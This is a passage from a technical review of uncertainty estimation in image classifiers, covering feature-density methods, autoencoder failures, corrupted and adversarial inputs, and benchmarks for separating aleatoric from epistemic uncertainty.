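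Mukhoti and colleagues show that the Gaussians that best describe the features are generally not the ones that give the most accurate class probabilities near the border between classes. Computing the probabilities from the feature Gaussians too would be simpler, but it can make them less accurate there.

#### The original experiments

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on Dirty-MNIST, their mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, and used Fashion-MNIST's images of clothes as the unfamiliar data. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothes overlapped with those for digits. In a residual network with spectral normalization, feature density separated the clothes from both kinds of digit. It worked less well in LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without residual connections.

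They also trained the residual network on growing shares of Dirty-MNIST. The feature density rose, while the softmax entropy stayed roughly the same. This is the expected result, because more training data should reduce the model's uncertainty from lack of data but not the uncertainty from ambiguous inputs.

Another experiment tested whether the scores help choose useful images to label. Training started with 20 labelled digits, and each round added five more from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels when digits were chosen by feature density, but peaked at about 50% with softmax entropy, because choosing digits with high entropy brought in ambiguous ones that did little to improve the network.

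The best-known result used colour photographs. The classifier had trained on CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), and the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. The AUC-ROCs, averaged over 25 runs, show how much each part of the method contributed:

| Score | Ordinary training | Spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| Feature density | 0.961 | 0.979 |

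Density outperformed softmax entropy even without spectral normalization, which improved only the density score. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.977 with five times the computation. These results were strong for 2021 but did not carry over to ImageNet-O, a harder test made up of photographs selected because classifiers mistake them for familiar objects. On that test, DDU reached 0.59 with a standard residual network, compared with 0.51 for softmax entropy.

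#### How the method has fared since

Later evidence supports DDU's pair of scores more clearly than its special training. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) repeated the Dirty-MNIST experiment in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*. They also took features from an earlier layer of an ordinary network, choosing one that separated the classes well but had not yet squeezed each class into a tiny cluster. They ruled out layers where the variation within classes was less than 20% of the total variation.

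| Network | Clothes vs digits (density) | Ambiguous vs clear digits (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, earlier layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, earlier layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On this test, spectral normalization did not help the residual network detect images of clothes, and the network detected ambiguity less well with it. For VGG-16, using an earlier layer raised the AUC-ROC on clothes from 0.93 to 1.00 without retraining. Developers can therefore sometimes avoid feature collapse by choosing a different layer, although clothes are an easy test for a digit classifier.

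Researchers still use DDU. *OCCUQ* (2025) applies it to a network that predicts what occupies each small cube of a three-dimensional scene, and Hofman and colleagues include it in their 2026 software package. But its reputation as a general solution has weakened. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites a warning by Postels and colleagues (2022) that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on the network's design and training. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) argues that DDU often fails to detect out-of-distribution inputs, partly because feature distances tend to become less informative as the number of dimensions grows.

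*CORE* found that feature-based scores also varied more between convolutional networks and transformers, a newer design, than any other group of scores it tested. Scores computed from the classifier's output varied the least.

### Why an autoencoder can miss simple images

In Weiss and colleagues' study, an autoencoder trained on digits detected clothes almost perfectly (1.00), but one trained on clothes detected digits no better than chance (0.49). If reconstruction error measured only unfamiliarity, both results should have been high.

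Weiss and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity, because patterns learned from clothes seem versatile enough to reproduce a few pen strokes, while those learned from pen strokes can't reproduce clothes.

Averaging the error over the whole picture probably adds to the effect, though this is an inference. A digit leaves most of the picture black, and black areas are easy to reconstruct. Suppose an item of clothing covers 400 of the 784 pixels, with an average squared error of 0.02 on those pixels and none on the background. The error for the whole picture is about 0.01. A digit that covers 100 pixels would need an average error of 0.08 on its strokes to match that. The autoencoder could therefore reconstruct the digit's strokes much less accurately than the clothes and still give both pictures the same score.

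By this explanation, when an autoencoder trained on digits receives images of clothes, their complexity and unfamiliarity both raise the error. When one trained on clothes receives digits, their unfamiliarity raises the error but their simplicity lowers it, so the two effects may roughly cancel. DSA and MDSA also did worse on the fashion task, but by much less.

Researchers have found related failures in other generative models, which learn to produce images like those in their training data. Many of these models estimate a likelihood for each image, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* cites several studies from 2018 and 2019 in which such models gave unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. A supervisor that treats a low likelihood as a warning can therefore miss unfamiliar images.

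It also argues that better models wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The probability that an input x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), but a generative model estimates only p(x), the likelihood under the training distribution.

The paper illustrates this with one-dimensional data. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although 2 is much more likely than −2 to be unfamiliar. Its AUC-ROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would give larger numbers lower likelihoods and reach 0.92, the highest possible for this data. But it would do very badly if the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, and developers usually don't know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will be like.

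Real images showed a similar mismatch. Generative models that described faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. On features from an ImageNet classifier, making a Gaussian model less accurate even improved detection.

A network can contain signs that an input is unfamiliar even when a reconstruction score misses them. *DUO* (2026) analyses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. In its theoretical setting, noisy unfamiliar inputs are more often ambiguous to the model between separate parts of the training data. This ambiguity affects the network's internal features but can be absent from the strongest variations in the output.

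### When a corrupted image also becomes ambiguous

Corruption starts as an epistemic problem but can become an aleatoric one if it destroys enough information. This fits the definition used by Weiss and colleagues, who treat missing information as a random influence that creates aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose blur has closed the gap at the top of a handwritten 4. Someone who saw the original still knows that it was a 4, so in that sense the label has stayed the same. The classifier receives only the blurred image x′. Its best possible prediction is an average over all the clean images x that could have produced x′:

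P(c | x′) = Σ P(x | x′) · P(c | x)

If 60% of those possible originals are 4s and 40% are 9s, P(4 | x′) is 0.6 and P(9 | x′) is 0.4. The image is then ambiguous by definition, even if every possible original was clear. If noise hides the digit completely, the probability of each class is its overall frequency, which is 0.1 for ten equally common classes.

Blur or noise can't make inputs less ambiguous on average, because it adds no information about the class. Rotation can make an image look like it belongs to a different class. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so 9 is a reasonable prediction for that image.

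As corruption gets worse, real networks often move towards the same evenly spread output that an ideal classifier would give. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gradually added noise to images or rotated them. The average predictions moved towards the class frequencies in the training data, which are the best prediction for a network that has to ignore its input. They found the same tendency across eight datasets, including a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, but not for adversarial inputs.

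Kang and colleagues traced this to the shrinking features that Pearce and colleagues had also observed. As images became less like the training data, their activations matched the directions used by the next layer's weights less well. The signal from the image weakened from layer to layer until the output depended mostly on the network's built-in constants, which by themselves produced roughly the class frequencies.

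*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) derives a similar result for an idealised network in the last phase of training. In that network, the features of unfamiliar classes shrink towards zero and the average output becomes uniform across the known classes. The theory covers only classes whose features have no component in the directions that the classifier uses, so it doesn't apply to a dog image that the network gives the features of a cat.

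Softmax-based uncertainty scores should usually rise with the severity of corruption, but a high score can have different causes. A person might still read a noisy 4 easily while the network's output is spread evenly across the digits because it wasn't trained on that kind of noise. More training could fix this. If the noise has hidden the digit completely, an evenly spread output is correct and more training can't improve it.

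Feature density can help detect corrupted images. Mukhoti and colleagues measured detection on CIFAR-10 images at increasing levels of corruption, averaged over all corruption types, and DDU's density did better than the other single-network methods they tested. However, low density shows only that the corrupted image is unusual. Because DDU checks density first, it would label both the readable and the unreadable 4 as out-of-distribution without reporting that one is also ambiguous.

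Methods that use several predictions can also confuse the two causes. Haußmann and colleagues trained networks to separate two partly overlapping, crescent-shaped groups of points, after removing all the training points from a square in the middle. Uncertainty in the overlap should be aleatoric, and uncertainty caused by the missing points should be epistemic. An ensemble of ten networks roughly separated the two. A popular approximation of a Bayesian network counted the uncertainty in the empty square as aleatoric. The cleanest separation came from a method that samples many plausible settings of the weights, which needs much more computation.

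Weiss and colleagues report an AUC-ROC of 0.78 for softmax entropy on the corrupted digits in MNIST-C. Mu and Gilmer had checked that people could still read these digits, so the result mostly reflects damage that leaves the class recognisable. Softmax scores would probably do better on digits too damaged to read, because an evenly spread output would then be correct.

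## Can uncertainty scores detect adversarial inputs?

In the study by Weiss and colleagues, MDSA separated adversarial digits from nominal ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.94, but the attacks targeted only the classifiers. An attacker who knows about the supervisor can also look for changes that don't trigger its alarm. Fog doesn't adapt to avoid detection, so good results on foggy test images are a better guide to performance in real fog than good results on adversarial test images are to performance against real attackers.

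### The case for detection

Almost any random arrangement of pixels looks like noise, so natural images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers call this part the manifold of natural images. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) hypothesize that adversarial images lie off the manifold. If so, these images should produce unusual activations, and unfamiliarity scores should detect them.

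*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) reported encouraging results for Bayesian neural networks, which use a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. The networks were uncertain about attacked images, much as they were about images with random noise.

Recent work also finds signs of attacks in a network's activations. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) report that the activations of attacked images typically have an unusual spread and are less stable when a little random noise is added. *GraphRectify* (2026) reviews earlier detectors and concludes that intermediate activations contain useful information that the confidence of the final prediction does not.

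### Why softmax scores depend on where the attack stops

Suppose an attack alters an image of a 4 in many small steps until the classifier labels it a 9. At first, the classifier gives the 4 a probability of 0.98 and the 9 a probability of 0.02. When the prediction changes, both probabilities are about 0.5 and the softmax entropy is about 1 bit, so an attack that stops there is easy to detect.

If the attack continues until the 9 has a probability of 0.99, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. The original image had an entropy of 0.14 bits, so the supervisor now ranks the attacked image as safer. Smith and Gal point out that an attacker can lower the entropy without intending to, because raising the probability of a wrong class, or lowering that of the right one, tends to produce a confident prediction.

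In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran three strong attacks on CLIP, a widely used model that classifies images by comparing them with short text descriptions. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. On most of the 16 datasets tested, all three attacks lowered both the accuracy and the entropy of the predictions.

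Uncertainty can also rise under attack. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), a landmine classifier's uncertainty rose from 0.28 to 0.56 as a simple one-step attack grew stronger. A softmax score may therefore be useful for one combination of model and attack but misleading for another.

### Is the uncertainty epistemic?

An adversarial image of a 4 still clearly looks like a 4 to a person, so P(c | x) is concentrated on one class and there is no aleatoric uncertainty. The error must come from what the classifier has failed to learn, so the uncertainty is epistemic by definition.

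This view is supported by the effect of adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images with their correct labels. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six established versions of it on CIFAR-10. With standard data augmentation, the resulting networks classified 50% to 56% of attacked images correctly. An ordinary network tested in *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) classified only 5% correctly, against a weaker attack with the same limit on pixel changes. Adversarial training can thus remove much of the problem, but nearly half of the attacked images still fool the networks, and accuracy on clean images was about 85% instead of 93%.

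But a network can make an error because of something it hasn't learned and still have a low epistemic score. Lu and colleagues split CLIP's uncertainty into an aleatoric part, based on how the probability is spread over the classes, and an epistemic part, based on the model's total evidence across all classes. They found that attacks can distort both.

### The argument from mutual information

Smith and Gal argue that the right score for detecting attacks is mutual information, which measures disagreement between a model's repeated predictions, because a supervisor based on entropy would flag ambiguous digits as attacks.

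They tested this by blending pairs of digits. Blending the digits' compressed versions in an autoencoder produced images that looked like real but ambiguous digits, while blending their pixels directly produced superimposed digits unlike anything in the training data. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend. Mutual information stayed roughly constant across the autoencoder blends but peaked midway between the two digits in the pixel blends.

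They then attacked a classifier of cat and dog photographs. With 20 dropout passes per image, mutual information had AUC-ROCs of 0.49 to 0.73, depending on the attack. The entropy of the averaged predictions had an AUC-ROC below 0.5 in almost every test, and as low as 0.04.

Smith and Gal also identified a weakness in their own argument, that mutual information can never exceed the total entropy. It is the total entropy minus the mean entropy of the individual predictions. If the averaged prediction for an attacked image gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99 and one other class 0.01, the total entropy is 0.08 bits, so mutual information can't be higher than that. If one pass gives a clean but slightly difficult image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, its mutual information is 0.09 bits, so the supervisor would flag it before the attacked image.

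The method therefore fails whenever the passes confidently agree on the wrong class. Smith and Gal found such agreement even without an attack, when they searched for images on which their dropout network was confident and found a meaningless shape that it classified as a 2. They attributed this to dropout being a crude approximation of a Bayesian network and expected better approximations to make models harder to fool. A small ensemble of dropout networks did remove some of the false confidence.

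Later tests gave little support for using uncertainty scores to detect adversarial inputs. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) showed that some adversarial images look like the originals and fool Bayesian networks without changing the uncertainty measures. Feng and colleagues then found several errors in Smith and Gal's code that had inflated the detection results. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than random, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

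Feng and colleagues also ran their own tests, including one of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method of sampling plausible weights that researchers regard as the gold standard but can use only on small networks. Half of the test images were clean and half were attacked. The team rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score about 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%.

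Against an attack that targeted only the predictions, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 63% on MNIST and 48% on Fashion-MNIST. Dropout and two other approximations scored between 20% and 39% on these datasets and CIFAR-10, which means they usually assigned lower uncertainty to attacked images than to clean ones. Better inference helped, but it beat random rejection only on MNIST, the easiest dataset.

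### What changes when the attacker knows about the supervisor

A standard attack generates one of the many altered images that would fool the classifier, without using any information about the supervisor. A high detection rate on such images shows that a typical one looks unusual, but some may look normal, and an attacker needs only one of those.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They concluded that adversarial images are much harder to detect than researchers had thought, and that the properties thought to distinguish these images from natural ones are not intrinsic to them. Many of the methods failed even against attackers who didn't know which detector was in use.

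An attacker can also alter invalid inputs to mislead an uncertainty score. When Feng and colleagues did this with pictures of clothes, a digit classifier tended to reject real digits before the clothes. Good results on unaltered invalid images therefore don't show that a score will work against an attacker who chooses the images.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Let ε be the largest change an attacker may make. Suppose a classifier with a supervisor is robust on some image: it accepts the original and classifies it correctly, and for every altered version within a distance of ε, it either raises an alarm or still predicts the right class. Tramèr proves that this system can be turned into a classifier that needs no alarms and is robust to changes of up to ε/2. Given a possibly altered image,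 the new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the original system. If there is no alarm, it uses that prediction.
2. If there is an alarm, it searches all images within ε/2 of the input for one that doesn't cause an alarm, and uses the prediction for that image.

The search always succeeds because the unaltered original is within ε/2 of the altered input and raises no alarm. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the prediction must be right.

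The search would take far too long on a real network. The result still matters because nobody knows how to make classifiers robust with more computation alone, and there is growing evidence that the limiting factor is data. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. An impressive detection result therefore implies an equally impressive result in robust classification, where progress has been slow.

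Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at a distance of 1.45. The best existing classifier reached 30% at that distance. The detector had probably not faced a strong enough attack, though the claim could still be true. Results for methods with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit the theorem closely, with 37% for a detector and 39% for a classifier at half the distance.

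### How robust are uncertainty estimates now?

An attacker can also raise uncertainty. *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that lower uncertainty, so that a system accepts inputs it should have checked, from attacks that raise it and flood the fallback with false alarms. If the fallback is a doctor, enough false alarms could make the service unusable.

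Ledda and colleagues find that adversarial training narrows the range over which an attacker can move the entropy, without any defence designed for the purpose. Their theory also shows the price. Suppose a task has two classes and the first has a true probability of z. In their idealised model, adversarial training leads the network to output

z − β(2z − 1)

where β measures how far an attack can still shift the output. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the output is 0.82, so the network is less confident than it should be.

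Sournac and colleagues are less optimistic about adversarial training. In their benchmark, networks that classified more attacked images correctly weren't reliably better at assigning high uncertainty to their errors. When the risk of error was capped at 5%, three strong methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images. A new training method that also stabilises the uncertainty estimates did better, but the main tests used attacks on the predictions, not on the uncertainty scores.

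The two findings are compatible because Ledda and colleagues measure how far an attacker can move an image's uncertainty, while Sournac and colleagues measure whether wrong predictions get higher uncertainty than right ones. A network could pass the first test and fail the second if its scores were hard to move but similar for right and wrong predictions.

Zhou and colleagues report more success by examining groups of inputs instead of single ones. Their method compares the activations of recent inputs with those of a clean reference set and controls its false alarm rate. Larger groups help because small differences add up. An earlier method of this kind detected 59% of groups of 20 attacked images and 91% of groups of 100. Zhou and colleagues' method detected almost all groups of 10 when attacks could change pixels by up to 4/255, and it remained effective against an attack designed with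 the method in mind.

This could warn an operator that an attack is under way, but it doesn't identify which predictions to discard. Harmless changes in the incoming images can also trigger the warning.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test includes attackers who know how the supervisor works and try to fool both it and the classifier. *GraphRectify* uses such attacks in its final evaluation. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also includes them, and separately trains its detector on one type of attack and tests it on four others. Testing on unseen types of attack is useful, but it can't replace testing on attacks that target the detector, since the unseen types may not be designed to fool the detector either.

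The test should also use a fixed threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold on clean images, with a target of 2% false alarms, and then measures how many attacked images the detector catches. Tramèr also recommends reporting the robust accuracy of the classifier and supervisor together. A cautious estimate is 100% minus the error rate on clean images, the false alarm rate and the rate of missed attacks. For one CIFAR-10 detector these rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%. The best classifier reached only 10% against perturbations half as large, which suggests that the detector's test was too weak.

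The attacks also need checking. If a model seems robust, Feng and colleagues advise testing it with larger changes, because if it withstands even those, the attack may be faulty. The main evaluation, however, should allow only changes that preserve the label. Tramèr describes a digit detector whose evaluation allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of another class, so an attacker could replace a 4 with a 9.

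### What an AUC-ROC of 0.94 means

MDSA is a better choice than softmax entropy against attackers who use standard tools and don't know about the supervisor, since it scores 0.94 to softmax entropy's 0.79 on the same digits. The 0.94 score doesn't show what share of attacks MDSA would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Tramèr excluded detectors evaluated only by such a score, because it provides no useful limit on how often an attacker could succeed.

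Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could target any of their supervisors. They think the unfamiliarity scores are clearly much harder to attack than softmax scores, but they didn't test this, and the record of earlier detectors gives little reason to rely on their view. An engineer who expects deliberate attacks should treat MDSA's 0.94 as a reason to test it against informed attackers, and until then assume that they could get past it.

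## Can uncertainty be split into an aleatoric and an epistemic part?

A supervisor's alarm doesn't normally show what caused the problem. Disentanglement would help by producing one score that reflects only aleatoric uncertainty and another that reflects only epistemic uncertainty. An image with a high aleatoric score and a low epistemic score would then probably be ambiguous, while one with the opposite pattern would probably be corrupted, adversarial or invalid.

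The usual split comes from the entropy formula for ensembles, which uses the members' mean entropy as the aleatoric part and their mutual information as the epistemic part. Weiss and colleagues' results cast doubt on this split, because their ensemble's mutual information detected ambiguous digits with an AUC-ROC of 0.84, although an epistemic score should not detect ambiguity. Researchers have since tested many more methods, but they disagree about what counts as success.

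### Two scores that rise and fall together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, implemented 19 methods of estimating uncertainty and ran them on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They also ran 18 of them on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. (The remaining method was unstable there and needed too much memory.)

Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles and MC dropout, give a range of predictions for each image, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the ImageNet images by each part and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. A second formula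 for splitting the uncertainty gave similar results.

The second score adds almost nothing to the first because their rank correlation is 0.99. Corruption is supposed to raise only the epistemic part, so corrupted images should lower the correlation between the scores. They lowered the correlations slightly on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones for networks to learn from. To estimate how much correlation this causes, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic scores with the disagreement among the people who labelled the images. The correlation was at most 0.45, well below 0.78. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because both the scores and the human labels are imprecise, which tends to lower a correlation.

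The researchers then looked for the best score for each kind of uncertainty, without requiring both scores to come from one formula. They tested epistemic scores by measuring how well each separated clean ImageNet photographs from corrupted ones at the second of five severity levels. A score based on the Mahalanobis distance, as MDSA is, did best. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which also measures how close an image's features are to those of the training data, came last with an AUC-ROC of 0.675.

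Disagreement among annotators in ImageNet-ReaL served as the test for aleatoric scores. Almost all methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with it, and none stood out as better. The Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with it, which is good for an epistemic score because it should ignore ambiguity. The Mahalanobis score also had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax classifier, so these two scores are much closer to being disentangled than any pair produced by the formulas.

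The benchmark probably overstates how well the Mahalanobis score would do in use. The score combines distances from several layers, and the researchers fitted the weights on corrupted images of the same severity as those in the test. Engineers rarely know the severity in advance. At the next level of severity, ensembles did better than the Mahalanobis score, and at the two highest levels it did worse than the ordinary softmax classifier. The aleatoric test is also imperfect, since many ImageNet-ReaL photographs have several labels only because they show several objects.

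Each half of the entropy formula also did well at the task meant for the other. The aleatoric half was almost always better than the epistemic half at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic half was notably good at predicting human disagreement. A score's name is therefore poor evidence of what raises it, and an engineer who wants to infer a cause has to test the score on inputs whose source of uncertainty is known. Those tests should use the same kind of data as the final system. When Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the methods by agreement with human annotators, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.08.

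### Correlated estimates of correlated quantities

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2026) that aleatoric and epistemic scores can be highly correlated and still be right. They prove that if the true quantities are correlated, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too. For example, suppose a collection of wildlife photographs contains few taken at night, and many of those are too dark to identify the animal. Night photographs then have more epistemic uncertainty because there are few of them, and more aleatoric uncertainty because many are too dark, so two perfect scores would both be higher for them than for daytime photographs.

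It also proves that checking each score only against its own kind of uncertainty isn't enough. A score that measures total uncertainty would pass both checks, because it rises with either kind. De Jong and colleagues therefore set two requirements:

- Consistency: each estimate rises when its own kind of uncertainty rises.
- Orthogonality: neither estimate responds when only the other kind changes.

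Nobody can observe the true uncertainties directly. The researchers instead change one kind at a time and use the resulting loss of accuracy to measure how much it has changed. They do this in two experiments:

1. They train networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. With less data, the epistemic estimate should rise and the aleatoric one should stay the same.
2. They randomly change the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training images. With more label noise, the aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic one should stay roughly the same.

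The second experiment only approximates ambiguity, since a wrong label doesn't make a clear picture of a cat ambiguous. The effect on the network is similar, though, because in both cases it learns from images that look alike but have different labels.

The results go into a single number, the uncertainty disentanglement error (UDE). If *a* and *e* are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, *A* and *E* are the true quantities, and ρ is the correlation between two of them, then

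UDE = ¼ ( |ρ(a, A) − 1| + |ρ(e, E) − 1| + |ρ(a, E)| + |ρ(e, A)| )

The first two terms measure failures of consistency and the last two measure failures of orthogonality. Perfect disentanglement gives an error of 0. If both estimates only followed total uncertainty, all four correlations would be 1 and the error would be 0.5.

De Jong and colleagues tested four ways of getting repeated predictions on two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain signals. With the entropy formula, the average errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.46, not far below the 0.5 that two estimates with no separation would score. Consistency was usually good, and most of the error came from orthogonality. Another method, in which the network predicts a variance for each raw class score, did worse in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

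The entropy formula did better on ImageNet, with an error of 0.25 for an ensemble trained from scratch. The table shows the size of each correlation:

| Estimate | With its own kind of uncertainty | With the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.999 | 0.947 |
| Epistemic | 0.974 | 0.015 |

The epistemic estimate met both requirements. The aleatoric estimate failed the orthogonality requirement, because it changed almost as regularly with the amount of training data as with label noise. If this result holds generally, a rise in mutual information indicates a lack of knowledge, but a change in the aleatoric estimate could come from either label noise or a lack of knowledge.

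The evidence for that is thin. The ensemble had three networks, the researchers ran the experiment once, and each correlation comes from only four points. A correlation near zero could also result from a rise followed by a fall. Every point is an average over a whole test set, whereas a supervisor has to judge single inputs. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good separation on average doesn't guarantee it for each input.

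How a network is trained also matters. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network had an error of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for an ensemble trained from scratch. Both of the fine-tuned ensemble's estimates had correlations above 0.9 with the wrong kind of uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining affected the earlier benchmark, since Mucsányi and colleagues used a pretrained network for ImageNet. Pretraining can't fully explain the benchmark's results, because the networks that Mucsányi and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 produced even higher correlations between the two estimates.

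An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should stay constant as the training set grows, but in two CIFAR-10 experiments it changed, and in opposite directions. When Mucsányi and colleagues increased an ensemble's training data from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, its average aleatoric estimate fell from 0.235 to 0.084. In de Jong and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment, the estimate rose with more data, probably because they went through the smaller training sets more often, which can make a network memorise its images and become overconfident.

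De Jong and colleagues also left one class at a time out of the training data and tried to detect its images, which are invalid inputs for the resulting classifier. The epistemic part of an ensemble's uncertainty detected them with an AUC-ROC of 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and 0.79 on Fashion-MNIST. The aleatoric part did almost as well, with 0.69 and 0.78, so a high aleatoric score doesn't rule out an invalid input.

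### Why the two parts limit each other

The entropy formula causes some of the trouble. With two classes, the total entropy can't exceed 1 bit, and the aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to the total, so if one part is 1 bit, the other must be 0.

If every member of an ensemble splits its prediction evenly between two classes, the formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. This is correct for an ambiguous image of a familiar kind, but the members might also split their predictions evenly because the image is unlike anything they were trained on. The epistemic score is 0 in both cases, so a low epistemic score isn't evidence that the image is familiar when the aleatoric score is very high.

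The limit is less strict when there are more classes. With ten classes, the maximum total is about 3.3 bits, so if each member splits its probability evenly between two classes, up to 2.3 bits remain for disagreement. The same problem occurs if every member spreads its probability over all ten.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, using the example of a learner that has no data. The learner has to predict the toss of a coin that could have any bias. Ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should then both be at their maximum. If aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to the total and share the same scale, the aleatoric part must be 0. But the coin may be fair, in which case its true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit. They conclude that subtracting ideal epistemic uncertainty from ideal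 total uncertainty gives at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

Mutual information isn't an ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty. If a learner considers every bias of a coin equally likely, the formula gives 0.28 bits of epistemic and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, although the learner knows nothing about the coin. Epistemic uncertainty reaches 1 bit only if the learner is certain that the coin always lands on the same side but doesn't know which. That learner knows more than the first, yet its epistemic score is much higher. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

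The aleatoric part has a related flaw. It is an average over all the possibilities to which the learner assigns probability, so it depends on those probabilities as well as on the data. If the probabilities are wrong, the aleatoric estimate will generally be wrong too, and the formula doesn't show how large the error is or in which direction.

Two methods can attribute uncertainty on the same inputs to different causes. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on rectangles increasingly close to square, which should mainly raise aleatoric uncertainty. A deep ensemble behaved roughly as expected. A Laplace approximation, which estimates a range of plausible weights around those of a single trained network, attributed most of the uncertainty to the epistemic part. When they tested both models on irregular polygons, almost only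 the epistemic part rose with the Laplace approximation, as it should, while both parts rose with the ensemble.

A supervisor using the Laplace approximation would therefore have reported a lack of knowledge for both the near-squares and the polygons. One using the ensemble would have identified the near-squares correctly but given a mixed result for the polygons. The images were the same, so the method caused the difference.

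These problems have led some researchers to look for other ways to represent uncertainty. One is to describe the learner's knowledge with a set of possible probabilities instead of a weighted average over them. Such a set can distinguish knowing that a coin is fair from knowing nothing about it. Wimmer and colleagues warn that splitting total uncertainty into the two parts isn't necessarily easier with sets.

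### Tests with a known answer

The most direct test would compare both estimates with the true values. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, built data that makes this possible in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026). They took the inputs from 13 real tables of data but generated the values to be predicted from random functions of a known type, with a known amount of noise. Combining the 13 tables with three types of function, four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing the training data gave 312 tasks, and they repeated each task ten times.

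Because the researchers know how the functions arose, they can calculate which ones are still plausible after a model has seen its training data. The noise determines the true aleatoric uncertainty. The true epistemic uncertainty is the extra error that the model should expect, averaged over all plausible functions. For squared errors it is

(variance of the plausible values) + (prediction − mean of the plausible values)²

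Suppose two functions are equally plausible, and at some input one gives 2 and the other gives 4. Their mean is 3 and their variance is 1. If the model predicts 5, its epistemic uncertainty is 1 + (5 − 3)² = 5. With a noise variance of 2, its total uncertainty is 7, which equals its expected squared error.

The second term matters because a model can be wrong even when its predictions show no uncertainty. If all members of an ensemble predicted 5, they would not disagree, so the ensemble's epistemic score would be 0 instead of 5.

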